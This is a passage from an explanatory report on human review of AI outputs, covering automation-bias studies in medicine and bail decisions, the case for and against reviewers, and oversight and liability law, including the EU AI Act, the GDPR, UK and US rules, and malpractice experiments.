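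Doctors at the time had also missed 80 of those 93 cancers, and the women learned of them only through symptoms or at their next screening. The arbitrators had some excuse for rejecting the AI's advice. Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and the AI had failed to mark it correctly in 36 of those. An arbitrator who checked the area the AI had marked could reasonably conclude that nothing was there.

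### The case for releasing outputs without review

A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI can get better results by always following it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* therefore raises the question of why a person should be involved at all, apart from ethical and legal reasons. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the city they studied could substantially reduce missed court dates and new arrests by automating release decisions.

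Human review also gets less useful as AI improves, because errors become rarer and reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of rare errors. Where a check is still necessary, software may do it better. Claude Code's automated check, for example, blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers refused. Reviewers could then spend their time where it makes more difference.

An organisation can also use people's judgement without giving them the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Combining answers from people and AI models gave better results than using either group alone, because they made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. This works only if people form their own opinion, so it doesn't save them time.

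### Reasons to keep a reviewer

**Rare errors can be catastrophic.** Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. The reviewer then spoils about 50 correct outputs for every error caught. If an error could kill someone and a spoiled output only causes a short delay, review is clearly worthwhile. But if the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, they spoil about 400 correct outputs for each one caught, and a second automated check might protect people better.

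An AI's error rate can also rise suddenly, as it did in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga and colleagues say such faults are not uncommon, and see their results as a warning against full automation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI needed a new threshold when British researchers tried it at 12 screening sites, because the cases there differed from earlier ones. A reviewer may protect people until someone finds the fault, though checking a random sample can also reveal it.

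**The reviewer may know something the AI doesn't.** A social worker may have just heard that a violent relative has moved in with a family. A better algorithm won't help if nobody gives it that fact. But extra information can also mislead, and most of the bail judges used theirs badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore argue that no single policy suits every reviewer. A court could let judges with a good record override freely and require the others to justify their overrides, but it would need many cases to tell the two groups apart. Even with almost 38,000 cases, most of the researchers' estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to separate them reliably.

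**Someone should answer for the decision.** A judge can explain why a particular defendant is in jail, whereas an official responsible for an algorithm's overall accuracy may never have heard of that defendant. But keeping a judge doesn't guarantee accountability. The economist Albright compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. One explanation is that a judge who follows the algorithm gets less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

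**People may have a claim to a human decision.** A defendant may want someone to listen before sending them to jail, even if an algorithm makes fewer mistakes. This claim doesn't depend on accuracy. But the person deciding may not listen. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions.

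A court could meet this claim more fully by reviewing fewer cases. The city's algorithm recommended release for 84% of defendants, who have little reason to object to a machine making that decision. If the court released them automatically, judges could spend about six times as long on each of the others. But judges could then no longer detain someone in that group whose danger is obvious from the police report but doesn't affect the score.

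## What does the law require, and who is liable when an override fails?

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to let people notice and override wrong outputs, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. Other laws already require a person to take part in certain decisions, such as refusing a loan or an insurance claim, but few specify how carefully that person has to check. If a reviewer misses an error and a patient is hurt, the patient may sue the reviewer.

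### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act classes a system as high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or reading many kinds of medical scan. Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Developers can build safeguards into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or both.

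The system must enable the reviewer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing what a score of 80% means
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
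- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The power to reverse an output matters when the output has already taken effect, as when a bank's system has rejected a loan application. The words "safe state" matter because stopping a system can itself be dangerous. For example, a system that controls a chemical process may have to cool the equipment before the system shuts off.

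The provision on automation bias requires little. A warning in a manual might make reviewers aware of the problem, but even the physicians in Pakistan who had 20 hours of AI training did worse when the AI's advice contained errors.

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of people in a railway station with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose the software wrongly matches 100 passers-by to wanted criminals, and each checker catches 60% of false matches. One checker would let 40 through, while two would let 16 through if their mistakes were independent, and more if both were working from the same blurred photograph. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more correct matches. If each checker wrongly rejects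 5% of them, the pair will reject almost 10%.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the uses in which a false match can do the most harm.

Article 26 of the Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave its radiologists no power to reject the tool's drafts would therefore break the rules, even if the developer had followed them.

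### When the duties apply

Article 14 was due to take effect for many systems in August 2026. A few days before the deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, because the technical standards that developers need and the national authorities that enforce the rules were not ready. The new dates are:

| High-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
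| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | When their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption in the third row could delay the duty for years. A company that sells at least one unit of a radiology tool before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. AI models change often, so many developers may lose this exemption quickly, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

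The same regulation softened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

Some of the systems discussed earlier fall outside Article 14. The Act excludes military AI, and vehicles have their own safety rules, such as UN Regulation 157. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it can delete files.

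### What "effective" leaves open

Article 14 sets no minimum review time, maximum workload or required catch rate, and it doesn't define "effectively". UN Regulation 157, by contrast, normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself.

There is good reason not to set a single time limit for overrides in a law that covers both recruitment and medical scans, because five minutes may be too long for a spelling check and too short for a chest CT. But without any limit, a developer might cite a working override button as proof of compliance, while a regulator might object that nobody uses it in time.

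Article 14 of the EU AI Act says oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risk, so a regulator has some basis to argue that a button that never prevents anything fails that test. The Act also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on Article 14, and technical standards may add detail. A sensible middle course would be to require developers to measure how many errors typical reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they wrongly change, under realistic conditions. Buyers could then compare products without lawmakers having to set a pass mark.

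### When a human decision is real

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it needs to for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

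An organisation can avoid these restrictions by involving a person in the decision, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computer's result without influencing it doesn't count.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's ability to repay debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain and delete data about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a low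 score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if the score did not count as a decision, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not have made a decision.

The ruling affects much more than credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner pointed out on the day of the judgment that organisations often use AI to prepare decisions in the same way. For example, if an employer's software scores 500 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20 without looking at the other 480, the software has in effect rejected those 480.

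The court didn't say how often a reviewer must disagree with a score for the decision to count as their own. A high rate of agreement is a poor test, since the scores may be right. A regulator would learn more by asking what the reviewer saw, how long they spent and whether they ever changed a wrong result.

### The United Kingdom's test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations saying that certain kinds of involvement do or don't count.

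The consequences of failing the test have changed more than the test itself. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards, in force since 5 February 2026:

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Generally allowed, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records |
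| Human involvement that avoids the rules | Developed in court rulings and guidance | "Meaningful" involvement, in the text of the law |
| Safeguards | Include human intervention and the right to contest the decision | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and the right to contest the decision |

According to a legal summary published by Chambers, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) considers a person meaningfully involved in a recruitment decision only if they can influence it before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A manager who hears about rejections afterwards isn't meaningfully involved. The ICO began consulting on new guidance in March 2026. In a draft impact assessment two months later, the ICO (2026) acknowledged evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

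The UK approach could make companies more honest about how they make decisions. A lender that can lawfully automate its decisions has less reason to employ someone to click "confirm" 400 times a day. But applicants lose some protection, because a person might review their case only if they know to ask.

### American rules for doctors and insurers

In the United States, whether a person can check an output helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. Congress has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the FDA still regulates radiology AI.

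The FDA's guidance on decision-support software, revised in January 2026, is stricter about software for time-critical decisions. A program that matches a patient's long-term treatment to published guidelines can be exempt, because the doctor can read the guideline and think about it. An alarm that warns of a life-threatening emergency generally can't be, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. In the 2022 version, the FDA linked this distinction to automation bias, which it considered more likely when people have to act quickly. The 2026 revision is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate, but the FDA kept its approach to time-critical decisions.

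This is one of the few places where official guidance accounts for how much time a person has to check. When a doctor has no time to check the software, the FDA can require the developer to show that it works. The rule is weaker where it assumes that a doctor who has time and information will use them. In the study of AI-drafted replies to patients, most doctors missed even a misspelt medicine name.

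Several states have passed laws on insurance denials. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to process treatment requests, but the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional can do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer can still let software approve requests alone, so people review the outputs most likely to harm a patient.

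The law sets no minimum time for reviewing a denial. A doctor who signs one in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors did on average, could hardly have considered the patient's medical history, but the patient would need the insurer's internal records to prove it. Arizona's law, passed in 2025, more explicitly requires the medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. But state insurance laws generally don't apply to the health plans that many large employers fund themselves.

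### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited fully automated decisions, some required that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some tried to make the official's role meaningful, for instance through explanations or training.

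The argument has two steps. First, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, because they defer to wrong outputs and override correct ones. Second, because of this, the policies legitimise flawed systems. A government can answer criticism of a biased risk score by pointing out that a judge makes the final decision. The score stays in use, and when something goes wrong, the judge is blamed instead of the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that built it.

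Green proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price agree that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without thinking about what that person can do. But correcting errors is only one possible role. A person may also explain a decision, treat the subject with respect, take responsibility or simply slow the process down. A judge who catches few errors might still be worth having for these reasons. The law should therefore state which role the person has and give them what they need for it.

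In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation at Oxford, accepts that reviewers are fallible and proposes checking them too. Laux borrows from democratic institutions, which limit terms of office and require officials to decide in groups and give reasons. These checks would cost more than adding one reviewer, and everyone in a group can still make the same mistake.

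Green's first step is too sweeping. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County and arbitrators in British breast screening often improved on the AI's output, and both had other evidence. But Green's conclusion doesn't depend on every reviewer failing. If some reviewers improve decisions and others make them worse, an agency should have to find out which kind it has, but few of the laws described here require this.

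### Who answers for a missed error?

A patient who sues for malpractice must generally show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. Missing an AI error isn't automatically a breach, because the court asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances. Evidence that most doctors miss such errors isn't a complete defence. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that courts now look less at what doctors customarily do and more at what a competent one would do.

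American medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, put the responsibility on the individual doctor. Under a policy their national federation adopted in 2024, which Ashoo quotes, the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any harm. It requires doctors to justify their decisions even when they can't explain how an AI reached its answer. The policy isn't a law, and it doesn't settle whether a court would also hold the hospital or the developer liable. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that there are few precedents.

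UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports an argument for this position. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that someone who will have to answer for a treatment weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. But they add that this responsibility is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision. A doctor with ten seconds per case can't do that.

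The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is unfairly blamed when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator likewise absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, public accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments or automation had left them with a poor grasp of what was happening.

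The idea describes people being blamed for more than they could control, so it doesn't excuse everyone who fails to intervene. Prosecutors charged the operator, but not Uber, over the Tempe crash. That case is mixed because she could have put down her phone but had no control over Uber's safety failings.

### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrides the AI

In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested whether how a radiologist works affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case that 282 adults read online. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give a clot-dissolving drug, but it can make bleeding in the brain much worse, so they order a CT scan first. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist disagrees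 and reports no bleeding, the patient gets the drug, and the bleed causes irreversible brain damage.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two versions. In the first, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the second, the radiologist read it without the AI, saw the flag and then read it again. The participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, meaning the skill and care that radiologists ordinarily use.

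| | Participants | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, after the AI's flag | 142 | 106 (74.7%) |
| Two readings, before and after the flag | 140 | 74 (52.9%) |

The gap is 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 11 to 33. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, and the patient suffered the same harm. The second radiologist did worse in one respect, missing the bleed twice, but participants seem to have given credit for the extra effort.

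The experiment can't separate the effect of reading the scan before seeing the flag from the effect of reading it twice. A third group, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would have shown whether forming an opinion first matters. Real jurors also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, and many claims settle before trial. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the bleed.

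Even if the result holds in court, a hospital that adopts double reading could lose fewer lawsuits and still miss as many bleeds as before. In the heart-sound experiment, forming their own judgment first did not help doctors catch errors.

Earlier work by the same team found that people blamed a radiologist more often when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist than when it had agreed. Bettelheim reports that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when a radiologist rejected the AI's correct warning of a brain bleed, and 78.7% did so in a similar case about lung cancer. Fewer sided with the patient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that records its AI's false alarms may therefore find it easier to defend a reasonable override.

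Tacconelli and colleagues found a smaller effect in a different kind of case. They asked American and German adults, and doctors at four German hospitals, to judge an oncologist whose patient was harmed by chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the oncologist had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The averages allow a comparison between oncologists who gave the same dose:

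| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Overridden | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Followed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Overridden | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

American adults rated an oncologist about 0.4 points lower for overriding the AI, whichever dose the patient received. The differences among German adults judging the unusual dose and German doctors judging the standard dose could be due to chance. The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, not juries. All the averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant still found an override reasonable.

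### What the fear of a lawsuit does to overrides

These judgements give doctors a reason to follow an AI's warning even when they think it is wrong. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, "this will be used against you". If they agree with a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary scan and somebody else pays for it.

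Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much the threat of a lawsuit could change a radiologist's overrides. Suppose half of an AI's warnings are false alarms, and the radiologist has a d′ (a measure of how well they distinguish correct warnings from false alarms) of 2. If they consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, they will reject 84% of the false alarms and 16% of the correct warnings. If the threat of a lawsuit makes rejecting a correct warning ten times as bad for them as accepting a false alarm, they will reject only 44% of the false alarms and 1.6% of the correct warnings. For every 100 warnings, that means about 20 more needless follow-ups and about seven fewer wrongly dismissed problems. Patients benefit overall if a dismissed problem is more than about three times as bad as a needless follow-up, which is plausible for a brain bleed but less so for a tiny nodule.

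Jurors are more forgiving of the opposite mistake, in which the AI misses a finding and the radiologist agrees with it. But missed findings are the AI errors that radiologists find hardest to correct, so liability puts the least pressure on them to search when the AI finds nothing, even though that is when searching is most needed.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Disclosure would help reviewers and juries. A complete shield would be riskier, because doctors who can't be held liable have less reason to check the AI's output.

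An EU directive that member states must apply to new products from 9 December 2026 explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defect in the software injures someone, a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to that person. A patient could claim full compensation from the developer of a defective tool even if a radiologist should have caught the error. National law would determine whether the developer could recover part of the money from the radiologist or the hospital.
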